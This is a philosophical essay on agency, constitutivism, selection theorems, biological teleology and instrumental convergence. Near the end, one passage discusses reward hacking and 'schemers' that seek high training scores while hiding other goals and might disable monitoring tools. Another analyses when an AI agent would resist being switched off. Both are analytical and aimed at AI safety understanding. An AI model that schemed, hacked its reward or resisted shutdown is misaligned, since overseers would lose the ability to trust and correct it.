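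Ferrero (2009) replies in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that agency isn't optional in the way that chess is. Playing chess, doing a job and keeping a promise are all exercises of agency, as is every other activity of this kind. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worth playing, but someone who considers whether to be an agent is already exercising agency by weighing reasons. People can stop being agents by dying or falling asleep, but even a person deliberating about suicide relies on the standards of agency to decide. A shmagent who really argued with a constitutivist would therefore be an agent, and one who only made the same sounds would pose no challenge to the theory.

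Enoch anticipated this kind of reply. He suggested that someone who couldn't escape agency might still take part without accepting its aims as his own. A man forced to play chess at gunpoint, for example, can make legal moves without caring whether he wins. Ferrero answers that the man is only pretending to play chess, but that no one can only pretend to act, because pretending is itself a genuine action.

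This is a good reply to a shmagent who claims to argue from outside agency. It does less to show that agency's aim has authority, because an aim could be necessary for deliberation and still not be worth having. Ferrero acknowledges that agency may not be able to validate itself. A person who assessed agency by its own standards might find that it didn't meet them.

Some philosophers think constitutivists don't need to give anyone a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no further reason to be one. Similarly, a man who had no reason to become a father may still have good reasons to feed his child. This comparison is persuasive because a child's needs seem important in themselves, so constitutivists still have to show that the aim of action matters in a comparable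 way. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) gives a different reason to doubt Enoch's objection, arguing that philosophers have overestimated it because both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

### Norms for a kind of creature, or for every agent

Foot's and Korsgaard's accounts have different consequences for agents that aren't human. Thompson thinks there could be a "merely Humean" species, whose members reason only about how to get what they want. A member that broke promises whenever it was convenient wouldn't be defective, because its life form doesn't include treating promises as reasons. On Korsgaard's account, anyone who acts, of whatever species, is committed to respecting other agents' choices. If her argument works, it applies to Dennett's survival robot and to Swampman, provided they act in the full sense. Foot would first have to say what life form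 they have, and the robot may not have one.

McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, extends the Aristotelian idea to things that aren't alive. He calls agents "teleologically constituted", meaning that the functions of their parts depend on the ends of the whole, and he applies this to robots and teams as well as animals. When a football player carries the ball into the end zone, his team scores, because the rules give him a role in the team's pursuit of its ends. McAdam thinks an animal's form is like such a set of rules. But this wouldn't give all agents the same norms, because a robot and a football team can have different ends. A player could also still ask why he should care whether his team wins.

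Constitutivism would cover agents of every origin, but not everything that counts as an agent in the broad sense. Ferrero uses "agent" to mean something that can respond to reasons, ask for them and give them. A bacterium can't do this, and neither can a rat that presses a lever for sugar.

On either account, a telos could at most determine which values an agent *ought* to have. The calculating man already has values, and no fact about his species or about action guarantees that they will change. To use a human telos to show that his values are mistaken, Foot's defenders must show that justice belongs to the human life form, even when someone like Callicles denies it. They must also explain why a man who prospers without justice has a reason to become less defective.

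Constitutivists have to identify an aim that all full agents share and show that specific values follow from it. Ferrero argues only that agency is inescapable and leaves it to others to derive the values. Some critics think the shared aim would be too general for specific values to follow from it. A careful thief may understand himself as well as an honest nurse does, so both seem to achieve self-understanding, the aim Velleman proposes. Even if values did follow, constitutivists would still need to show that an aim has authority over people because they can't act without it.

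Foot, Korsgaard and a follower of David Hume could agree on all the ordinary facts about the calculating man, including what he wants, how he reasons and how much other people depend on justice. The Humean would say he has no reason to be just unless it serves something he cares about. Foot thinks he has a reason to be just because he is human, and Korsgaard thinks he commits himself to one whenever he acts. But none of them has to say that natural selection gives the woman who doesn't want children a reason to have them.

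## What does selection require of an agent's design?

Selection affects which agent designs persist, though it may not give anyone a reason to act. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth proposed that researchers look for general results about which agent designs selection favours.

The selection process could be natural selection, the training of a neural network, or a market in which unprofitable firms close. The conclusion is about the form of the surviving designs, such as whether they rank all outcomes on a single scale or keep a model of their surroundings. Wentworth calls this form a "type signature", a programmer's term for the kinds of input and output a piece of software has. For example, a goal's type signature could be "a number for each outcome", whether the agent wants children or rare stamps.

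Many of these results show only that designs without some property do worse than an available alternative. To conclude that selection will remove those designs, we must also assume that the process penalises their worse performance and can find the alternative. Evolution often can't find it. Human eyes, unlike octopus eyes, have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, and no series of small improvements has led from one arrangement to the other.

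### How much to bet

The Kelly criterion, named after the physicist John Kelly, is unusual in being directly about which agents come out ahead. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a bettor can stake any fraction *f* of her wealth on heads at even odds. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many rounds, the average change in the logarithm of her wealth settles near

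*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* is 0.2, so she should bet a fifth of her wealth each time. The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 rounds.

| Stake each round | Log growth per round | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 50% | −3.4% | $3.34 | $1.4 million |
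| 100% | Ruin at the first loss | $0 | $8.3 billion |

Betting everything gives the highest expected wealth only because a tiny chance of a very large fortune raises the average. The chance of surviving 20 rounds is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004.

After many rounds, nearly all the money therefore belongs to people who bet about a fifth of their wealth each round. They behave as if they wanted to maximise the logarithm of their wealth, but they may want something else. One may be saving for a hospital, another following her grandfather's rule, and a third copying the second. Selection removes people who bet too much or too little, whatever their reasons.

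The strategy that selection seems to favour depends on the number of rounds. If 100,000 people start with a dollar each and bet everything each round, about four of them will have money left after 20 rounds, with over a million dollars each. Together they will have far more than 100,000 people who bet a fifth of their money each round, whose wealth will average about $2.19. Selection might therefore seem to favour recklessness after 20 rounds, but after another 20 the four will almost certainly have nothing.

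The result also assumes that the bets are independent, that gains and losses multiply, and that the bettor cannot replace lost money from outside. Some living things face similar conditions. If all the seeds of a desert plant sprout in the same year, one drought can end its lineage, so plants that keep some seeds dormant may do better over many years even though they leave fewer descendants in a good year. But someone with a salary who bets a few dollars at a time has little reason to follow Kelly's rule.

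### Preferences that an exploiter can use

Coherence arguments use the threat of loss to reach a conclusion about preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who has three possible contracts:

- **A:** a full professorship at $5,000
- **B:** an associate professorship at $5,500
- **C:** an assistant professorship at $6,000

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige is worth giving up $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. He starts with A, and the dean charges him $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

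An academic who knew the dean's plan could avoid this. He would foresee that taking B would lead him to pay for A, and he prefers C to A with a fee, so he would stop at C. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers to catch people who plan ahead. The dean now announces three offers in advance, and the first one the academic accepts is final:

1. Pay $20 to keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

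If the academic refused all three offers, he would keep A for nothing. But he knows that he would accept the third offer, because he prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. So the first offer is a choice between B and paying $20 for A. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays the $20 for A, the contract he already had.

This argument assumes that his preferences stay the same and that he chooses at each point by looking only at what he can still get. Gustafsson calls the second assumption *Decision-Tree Separability*.

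Gustafsson uses arguments like this to defend expected utility theory. According to the theory, an agent's preferences fit a function *u* that gives each outcome a number. The agent prefers whichever option has the higher value of Σ *p*(*o*)*u*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit such a function if and only if they meet four conditions:

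- **Completeness:** of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y to the agent, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, mixing each with the same chance of Z doesn't change that.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

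Gustafsson thinks that money pumps justify the first three and that something close to a money pump justifies continuity.

Writers on AI safety have often inferred that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because otherwise the systems would follow *dominated* strategies, which are worse than some alternative in one respect that the agent cares about and better in none. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems cited for this inference shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't mention dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments do, but they aren't theorems, and they rest on assumptions that an advanced agent might not satisfy.

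Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete.

An exploiter could offer to swap her egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and lose a dollar, but her preferences don't require her to. She can avoid the loss with a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. If she has given up the egg, she then keeps the album, because she likes the egg minus a dollar less than the egg. Thornley argues that this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness. If she also knows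 what offers are coming, can plan ahead, and has transitive strict preferences, the policy never requires her to act against those preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to her either.

Her policy conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, because whether she accepts the egg less a dollar depends on what she gave up earlier. Gustafsson argues against sticking to plans in this way, but his argument is about what rationality requires. Selection removes a design only if that design loses something, and hers doesn't. Thornley's objection therefore seems right about selection, at least for agents that can remember what they have turned down.

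A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replies that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. The commenter would include any result showing that agents who avoid harming their own interests, in some sense, are also coherent in some sense. This broader definition is reasonable, but it doesn't support the conclusion that an agent must have a single utility function.

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth describes a similar argument that agents with internal states, such as memories, can avoid dominated strategies by acting like a committee. The committee accepts a change only if it benefits at least one member and harms none. If one member wants the egg and the other wants the album, the committee keeps whichever it already has. It has no single ranking of the two, but no exploiter can lead it to a result that both members like less.

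### What a regulator has to know

Other results are about an agent's information. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator as successful and simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. If this were true in the ordinary sense of "model", selection for good control would always produce agents that model their surroundings.

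The usual example, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, is a thermostat. It responds to changes in the temperature outside, and a good one keeps the temperature indoors as predictable as possible. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that at the same outdoor temperature, the thermostat sometimes produces one indoor temperature and sometimes another. It could make the indoor temperature more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best thermostat therefore produces one indoor temperature for each outdoor one.
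2. If several heating settings would produce that indoor temperature, switching between them is needless complexity. The simplest of the best thermostats therefore always responds in the same way to the same outdoor temperature.

Conant and Ashby count this fixed response as a model. Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that, by this standard, a regulator that merely copied its input would contain a model of the system, however complex the system was. Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly.

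Perfect knowledge is the easier assumption to remove. A regulator with uncertain information does best by acting on the probabilities its information supports, so the simplest of the best regulators responds the same way whenever those probabilities are the same. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also allows the same system state and regulator response to lead to different outcomes by chance. But neither change shows that the regulator works out probabilities internally, because it only has to act as if it did.

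Wentworth then gives four conditions under which the best regulator really must store a model:

- It makes the best possible decisions.
- Some information arrives early, and it must keep what it needs until more arrives.
- Storing information is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- The later information can present it with many different decisions.

Suppose a fox is in either the eastern or the western wood, and in the morning a rabbit sees tracks that suggest the fox is in the eastern one. In the afternoon, the rabbit learns how much better the grass is in the east. If meeting the fox is 10 units worse than avoiding it, and the eastern grass is worth 5 units more, the rabbit should go east when the chance that the fox is there is 70 per cent, but west when the chance is 80 per cent. A rabbit that remembered only that the fox was "probably east" would sometimes choose badly.

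If the difference in the grass can vary enough, any two different probabilities will lead to different best choices on some afternoon. The rabbit must therefore remember the probability itself, though it can forget what the tracks looked like. This is a much better reason to attribute a model to an agent. But the argument assumes that the rabbit decides perfectly and uses the smallest possible memory, and selection rarely produces either. A real rabbit may store more than it needs or sometimes go to the wrong wood.

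Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem differently, by making the model part of an observer's interpretation. The observer chooses which joint states of the agent and its surroundings count as good. The agent is a good regulator if the agent and its surroundings, once in some set of good states, never leave that set. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the states that the set pairs with that internal state.

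Suppose a heater switches on when a room cools to 20 degrees and off when it warms to 24, and the temperature changes by at most one degree between readings. An observer could interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 25. These beliefs change consistently with the heater's readings. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has such an interpretation.

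Because the result covers every regulator, some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes, while a detective's beliefs change in detail as she questions witnesses. Virgo and colleagues think that most interesting systems fall between these extremes, but they don't yet measure how far a given system is from the doorstop. Selection for good regulation therefore guarantees very little about what happens inside an agent, unless the task requires more than one internal state.

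### Reaching many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, specify a task demanding enough to require a world model. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals on request, and define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They don't accept a fixed response as evidence of a model, because a regulator that did the same thing in every situation would then count as having one.

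The goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, such as fetching a tool and then opening a door, or choices between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If the best possible agent would reach a goal with probability *q*, this one must reach it with probability at least *q*(1 − δ), where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can work out from such an agent's choices the true probability *P* of any transition, with an error of at most

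√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an action that works half the time and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error in the model the agent reveals is at most 0.1 if it can manage goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can manage goals of 5,001 steps. An agent that fails fairly often can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which option it pursues. For example, an experimenter might want to know how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it. She asks the robot to choose between making the door open at most 10 times in 50 pushes and making it open more than 10 times. She then raises the threshold above 10 and repeats the question. If the robot changes its choice at about 35, she can infer, without looking inside it, that the door probably opens on about 70 per cent of pushes.

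Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing useful about them. The average error in the recovered model still fell at about the rate the theorem would predict as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem applies only where the agent can see the full state of its surroundings, the rules of the environment don't change, and every state can be reached from every other. The model can also miss rare events, because an agent can do well while being badly wrong about how rare they are. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at such goals even though its choices give no information about the probabilities.

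"Contain" is also slightly misleading, because the theorem shows that the agent's choices carry the information in a world model. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, and no single part of the agent has to store it. For selection, the main limit is that the theorem applies only when a process rewards success at many long goals. *E. coli* has survived for a very long time by climbing gradients, which doesn't require success at many long goals.

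### Requirements that depend on rivals

A door opens just as often however many robots know about it, but among living things the success of a design often depends on the other designs around it. Some moths' colour, for example, protects them only while it is rare. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy* in 1973 to deal with such cases. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone follows it, no rare alternative can spread.

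Let *E*(X, Y) be the payoff, in offspring, to an animal that follows strategy X against one that follows Y. A strategy I is stable if, for every alternative J, one of these is true:

- *E*(I, I) > *E*(J, I), so J does worse against the common strategy.
- *E*(I, I) = *E*(J, I) and *E*(I, J) > *E*(J, J), so J does equally well against the common strategy but worse when it meets itself.

The standard example has two strategies, hawk and dove. Suppose two animals compete for food worth 4 units. Two hawks fight until one is injured and loses 10 units. Doves never fight. A dove that meets a hawk leaves with nothing, and two doves each get half the food on average.

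| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 2 |

Neither strategy is stable when every animal uses it. A single hawk among doves gets 4 units per contest while the doves get about 2, so hawks spread. A single dove among hawks gets nothing, but the hawks average −3, so doves spread. When 40 per cent of the animals are hawks, both strategies average 1.2 units. Animals would average 2 units if all of them were doves, but selection can't keep the population there.

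So whether selection requires an animal to fight depends on what its rivals do. Even the equilibrium doesn't determine each animal's design, because the same balance results if 40 per cent of the animals always fight or if every animal fights 40 per cent of the time. Selection in this example fixes how often fights occur, but any one animal might always fight, never fight, or choose at random.

### Different motives, the same behaviour

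Training can leave an agent's motives even more open. In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* to predict what motivates trained AI systems. Mallen explains it further in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The model treats a neural network as containing *cognitive patterns*, meaning whatever in its processing drives its behaviour. A pattern gains influence in training to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads the training process to strengthen or keep it.

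Consider a network that learns to write computer programs. Another program runs tests on its work, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Writing good code earns a high score, but so does writing the expected answers into the code, which is an example of *reward hacking*. Mallen describes three kinds of pattern that could produce this behaviour:

- **Fitness-seekers** want a high score, or the influence that comes from being selected, for its own sake.
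- **Schemers** want something else in the long term. They seek a high score because it will keep them in place until they have more power to get it.
- **Kludges** want a mixture of things that tended to earn high scores, such as code that passes its tests and users who are pleased.

Each of these would do whatever earns the highest score in training, so people can't tell them apart by their scores. The difference could matter a great deal once people start using the system. A schemer might disable the tools that people use to monitor it. A kludge might keep writing expected answers into code, but Mallen thinks it is unlikely to pursue strategies very different from those that worked in training. People who see an AI system cheat on a test therefore can't tell from that alone how worried to be.

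The argument assumes that each pattern behaves in whatever way makes it most likely to be selected. Real training usually stops short of that, so small differences between patterns may remain. A schemer must work out that a high score serves its plans, and it may get this wrong, while a kludge just likes passing tests. Which pattern appears first also matters, because training is unlikely to replace one that already gets the highest score. Both considerations could help researchers predict which motive is more likely, though neither clearly favours one motive in every case.

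Mallen also thinks the model leaves out important causes of motivation. An AI system might change its aims by reflecting on them, and he says this reflection could turn out to be the main influence. Systems that remember more and communicate with one another might also pick up motives through something like culture, as people do. He expects both to matter more as systems stay coherent for longer.

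### What the survivors want

We can infer very little about an agent's ends from the results about form and information. The academic is safe from the dean's money pump as long as his preferences are consistent, whether he prefers prestige or money. Richens and colleagues' experimenter chooses the robot's goals, so we can't tell from the robot's world model what it would do if she left it alone. A stamp collector and a doctor can both follow Kelly's rule despite having different goals.

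But a design persists only if pursuing its goals tends to keep it or its copies in existence in the environment where selection takes place. For example, a bettor who wants to give away all her money on Friday will have none left to bet on Saturday, however well she plays.

How tightly selection restricts an agent's goals probably depends on how much the agent understands. A rat doesn't know that it needs energy to survive and breed, so it needs to like the taste of sugar. If rats wanted only to see the sky, most would starve. A person who wanted only to see the sky would realise that she had to eat first, and might live as long as anyone else. She could still make mistakes that a direct liking for food would prevent, which may be one reason people have both appetites and plans. But selection for long-term planning, which favours good world models, also lets agents with very different goals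 survive by behaving in much the same way.

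## Does a telos help explain which agent designs persist?

Selection already explains why so many bacteria run and tumble, since cells that swam this way found more food and left more copies. Saying that the design persists *because of its telos* may add to this explanation or only restate it, depending on what a telos is.

### The circle in "it persists because of its telos"

If a telos is a selected effect, the argument goes like this:

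1. A design's telos is whatever effect of the design caused selection to preserve it.
2. The telos of running and tumbling is reaching food.
3. Running and tumbling therefore persists because of its telos.

If a design's telos is defined as the effect that made it persist, then "the design persists because of its telos" means only that it persists because of the effect that made it persist. That is true of every design that selection has preserved, so it can't explain why one design survived while others died out.

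The explanation is no longer circular once it distinguishes past from present. "Bacteria run and tumble today because cells that did so in the past reached more food" is a historical claim that could be false. The genes for tumbling might have spread only because they sat next to more useful genes on the chromosome, in which case reaching food would be a lucky side effect. The explanation becomes circular again only if someone infers the telos merely from the design's survival.

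The dated claim explains why the design exists now. To predict that it will last, we must also assume that selection still favours the same traits. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) mentions insects that lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Selection presumably favoured laying eggs on flat, shiny surfaces because those surfaces were usually ponds. Now that many of them are glass or cars, insects with the same telos are less likely to persist.

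A biologist who knew enough about the insects and their surroundings wouldn't need to know their telos at all. Suppose lightning created a whole population of these insects, identical to an ordinary population, and both lived beside the same car park. On the selected-effects account, the new insects would have no telos. The biologist would still make the same forecast for both populations:

*P*(persists | traits, surroundings, telos) = *P*(persists | traits, surroundings)

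A telos can be good evidence for someone who doesn't know how useful a trait is now. If selection has maintained the trait for a million years, it probably still does something useful, even if nobody has worked out what. But the trait's present usefulness affects whether the design lasts, and the telos is only a way to estimate that usefulness.

### Individuals that last and designs that last

A telos based on self-maintenance avoids the circle, because closure of constraints is a fact about how a system works now. The argument from self-maintenance to persistence has three premises:

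1. A system with this telos repairs and replaces its own parts.
2. Systems that do this last longer than similar systems that don't.
3. A design persists if the individuals that have it last.

These premises would imply that designs whose members maintain themselves tend to persist, but the third is false because a design can die out while its members live for centuries. Let *s* be the chance that an individual survives the year, and *m* the average number of new individuals it adds that year. The population then changes by a factor of *s* + *m* each year.

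Suppose 99 per cent of one kind of creature survive each year, but they never reproduce. After 500 years, fewer than 1 per cent of them are left. Creatures of another kind all die within a year but each leave an average of 1.02 offspring. After 500 years, they are about 20,000 times as numerous as at the start, provided they don't run out of food or space.

Some animals come close to the second pattern. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and bleeding in the gut. They die soon afterwards, while males that experimenters kept from mating lived longer. DiFrisco and Gawne point out that human intuitions about harm can't settle whether mating this way is adaptive. A biologist has to find out whether males that do tend to have more offspring than males that don't.

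Persistence of the individual and of the design also come apart in more familiar cases:

| Case | Does the individual maintain itself? | What keeps the design going |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific salmon | Yes, until it spawns | Its offspring |
| Worker honeybee | Yes, until she stings a mammal | The queen's offspring |
| Mule | Yes | Breeders who cross donkeys with horses |
| Seedless banana plant | Yes | Growers who plant its shoots |
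| Hammer | No | People who make more hammers |

Self-maintenance is neither sufficient nor necessary for a design to last. A mule repairs its own body as well as a horse does, but mules would soon disappear if people stopped breeding them. Hammers are common even though they don't repair themselves.

A defender could say that the organisation that maintains itself is larger than the individual, and might include a salmon's offspring or a bee's whole colony. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Pierrick Bourrat and Andrew Barron offer a test for where the organisation's boundary lies. They ask whether a thing could maintain itself and reproduce if someone moved it to a random place in its normal environment. A heart couldn't, because a surgeon would have to connect it to the right blood vessels. Most whole organisms could, and so could many insect colonies,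 such as the honeybee hives that beekeepers routinely move.

The test gives less clear results for things that depend on helpers. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that cells copy into other places in the genome. Some carry instructions for the proteins that do the copying. Others lack them and rely on the first kind's proteins. Bourrat and Barron say the dependent ones pass the test in a cell that contains those proteins and fail in one that doesn't. They acknowledge that choosing the relevant environment is partly arbitrary. By the same reasoning, a banana plant might pass if its normal environment includes growers.

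Self-maintenance does help predict what will happen if the helpers leave. Wild wheat scatters its own seed, while cultivated wheat holds its grain on the stalk until someone threshes it. The two might be equally common in a region now, but the cultivated wheat would probably dwindle if the farmers left. An ecologist could make the same prediction by estimating how well each plant would reproduce without farmers. Asking what the plant does for itself gives her a reason to consider conditions without farmers, but it doesn't identify a cause of persistence beyond the plant's design and its success at reproducing.

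### Purposive organisms as causes of evolution

The biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh give purposive organisms a larger role. They argued in 2022 that biologists who focus on genes leave gaps in their explanations of how organisms develop, what they inherit and where new traits come from. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), they think agency can help to fill these gaps. Their case, with Walsh's wider work, suggests an argument about evolution:

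1. Organisms adjust their behaviour and development to reach their goals, sometimes in conditions their ancestors never met.
2. These adjustments can change which traits selection favours in their descendants.
3. An organism's goals explain its adjustments in a way that mechanisms alone don't.
4. So organisms' purposes help to explain the course of evolution, including which designs persist.

Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* explains the third premise. Suppose a cheetah turns left while chasing a gazelle. Its nerves and muscles caused the turn, but the goal explains why it turned left and not right. If catching the gazelle had required turning right, the cheetah would have turned right. If it had had a different goal, it would have done whatever that goal required. An experimenter can test this by changing the circumstances while keeping the goal the same, or by changing the goal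 while keeping the circumstances the same. An amoeba hunting smaller cells shows a similar pattern, although it follows chemicals and has no nerves.

Goals give a short explanation that covers both the cheetah and the amoeba. But a complete account of the cheetah's nerves and muscles would also imply that it would have turned right if the gazelle had, so mechanisms can explain this fact too. Fulda accepts that mechanisms realise agency, but argues that an adequate account must also show why explanations by goals are indispensable. Even if goals are indispensable for explaining the chase, that doesn't show that they explain why cheetahs still exist. Fulda treats the purposiveness of organisms as a separate problem from functions based on natural selection.

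Sultan and colleagues define agency partly as a living system's capacity to participate in its own persistence. Saying that organisms persist because they have this capacity would therefore be close to circular. A non-circular explanation would have to specify which of an organism's activities help it persist and how, and it would then rest on those activities rather than on the concept of agency.

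DiFrisco and Gawne object to the whole approach because they think the capacity for goal-directed behaviour doesn't explain any biological phenomenon and is itself something for biologists to explain. They think existing biological explanations are enough, except for human thought and perhaps that of a few other animals with complex nervous systems. Mechanisms explain how an organism reaches its goals, and natural selection explains why it tends to do things that help it survive and reproduce.

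One of DiFrisco and Gawne's examples is a wound that closes. They argue that citing the body's goal of healing doesn't help predict when healing will fail, as when a tumour forms. The signals between cells, and the feedback that controls them, can help explain both outcomes. DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that anyone can show that a whole organism causes its parts to change. An experimenter can alter a protein, an antenna or the temperature of a cell, but can't alter the whole cell without altering some of its parts. They therefore challenge defenders of agency to show something the idea can do for research that existing explanations can't do better.

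This second argument is less persuasive, because a goal might be a property of the organism that an experimenter can alter. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that other properties of whole systems can be altered, such as a cell's voltage, which affects the proteins in its membrane. Similarly, the experiments that put rats off their food pellets changed how much the rats wanted the pellets and then measured the effect on lever-pressing. An equivalent experiment on a bacterium is much harder to imagine, because nobody has identified a separate state in it that represents the goal.

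In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He sees agency as something that evolution produces and biologists can study, like vision or photosynthesis. Saying that selection favoured eyes doesn't explain how they work. Similarly, saying that foxes are adapted to chase hares doesn't predict which way a hare will dodge, or whether a tired fox will give up. Whatever the fox does, a biologist can attribute it to some adaptive tendency. Ball had already argued in a 2023 survey for the John Templeton Foundation that accepting agency as real needn't threaten the standard theory of evolution.

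Ball is right that selection doesn't explain how a particular chase unfolds, but DiFrisco and Gawne use mechanisms to explain that, so his examples don't reveal a gap in their account. He also seems to agree with them that agency needs explaining. His comparison with vision suggests a better reply, which is that something that needs explaining can also explain something else. Selection and optics explain how hawks came to see so well, and their eyesight then explains why they catch so many mice. Similarly, goal-directed behaviour could be a product of selection and also help to explain why the animals that show it survive. The remaining dispute is whether calling a particular behaviour "goal-directed" adds anything to a description of it.

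According to Quanta Magazine, Sultan replies that her idea of agency involves nothing "spooky" and no conscious desires, and that its widespread existence is a testable hypothesis. This answers the suspicion that she believes in a special life-force. But it also makes her position look more like the view Samir Okasha describes there, that "agency" is often just a grander name for an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions.

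### When behaviour changes first

Biologists already accept that behaviour can affect the course of evolution, which they call *behavioural drive*. A related process, the *Baldwin effect*, could work like this. Suppose some birds start eating a new fruit and others learn from them. Birds whose beaks suit the fruit then raise more chicks, so the genes for such beaks spread. If birds that take to the fruit without being taught also do better, a liking for it may eventually become inborn. The first birds changed which genes spread by eating the fruit, even though they had no gene for eating it.

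This supports the claim that adjustments can change what selection favours, but it doesn't show that purposes matter. If a storm had blown the birds to an island where only that fruit grew, selection would have favoured the same beaks. To show that the birds' purposes affected their persistence, a researcher would have to compare birds that looked for food with birds that moved and pecked at random. Birds that looked for food should find something edible more often when their usual food runs out, so more of their populations should last long enough for selection to improve their beaks.

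An animal's response to its environment can come before a genetic change without serving any of the animal's goals. In the 1950s the biologist Conrad Waddington heated fruit fly pupae, and some of the adult flies lacked a small vein in their wings. He bred from these flies and repeated the treatment over many generations. Eventually some flies lacked the vein even without the heat. The missing vein didn't benefit the flies, and it became more common because Waddington chose which ones would breed. So Walsh and Sultan's argument requires an organism's response to be directed at a goal as well as to come first, and the fact that it was directed at a goal must have affected what happened next.

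*Forces, friction and fractionation*, a 2017 review of Walsh's book *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution*, praises him for providing "an alternative vocabulary" to the idea that biology is fundamentally only about genes. A better vocabulary may lead biologists to ask better questions, but Walsh needs more than that to show that purposes explain which designs persist.

### Staying in existence as a means

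An agent might also keep itself going because of some quite different goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, which writers on AI safety call *instrumental convergence*. A capable agent with almost any final goal would tend to find the same things useful, such as resources and its own survival. Applied to survival, the argument is:

1. The agent is more likely to reach its goal if it continues to exist.
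2. It can recognise this, and it can do something to protect itself.
3. Protecting itself helps the goal more than it costs.
4. So the agent will tend to protect itself, whatever its goal is.

The third premise can fail. Let *a* be the amount by which protection raises the agent's chance of surviving. Let *p* be the chance that someone reaches the goal if the agent survives, and *r* the chance if it doesn't. If *c* is the loss in the chance of success from spending effort on protection, protection is worthwhile only when

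*a*(*p* − *r*) > *c*

An agent that wants a bridge built has little reason to protect itself if other builders would finish the bridge just as well, because *p* and *r* are then about equal. If a better builder would replace it, *r* is higher than *p*, and the agent should step aside. The argument therefore predicts self-protection only for agents that are hard to replace in pursuing their own goals.

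Fourie regards these tendencies as cases of hypothetical necessity, in which an end that people impose on an AI system requires the system to keep running. What an end requires depends on the surroundings and on how long the task takes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone will switch the system off. Preventing this would raise the system's chance of finishing a one-day task by at most 1 percentage point, but could raise its chance of finishing a 100-day task by as much as 63 points. Fourie therefore suggests having AI systems plan over shorter periods, though he thinks people can only manage such tendencies, not eliminate them.

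But an end can require something without bringing it about. A house requires bricks, but many planned houses never get any. For an end to explain why a system keeps running, something has to connect the requirement to what happens, such as a planner that works out what the end requires or training that rewards meeting the requirement. Fourie allows that other cases are accidental. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. Similarly, an office might automatically back up all its software, including a system with a long task to finish. The backup would help the system reach its goal, but the goal wouldn't explain why the system survived.

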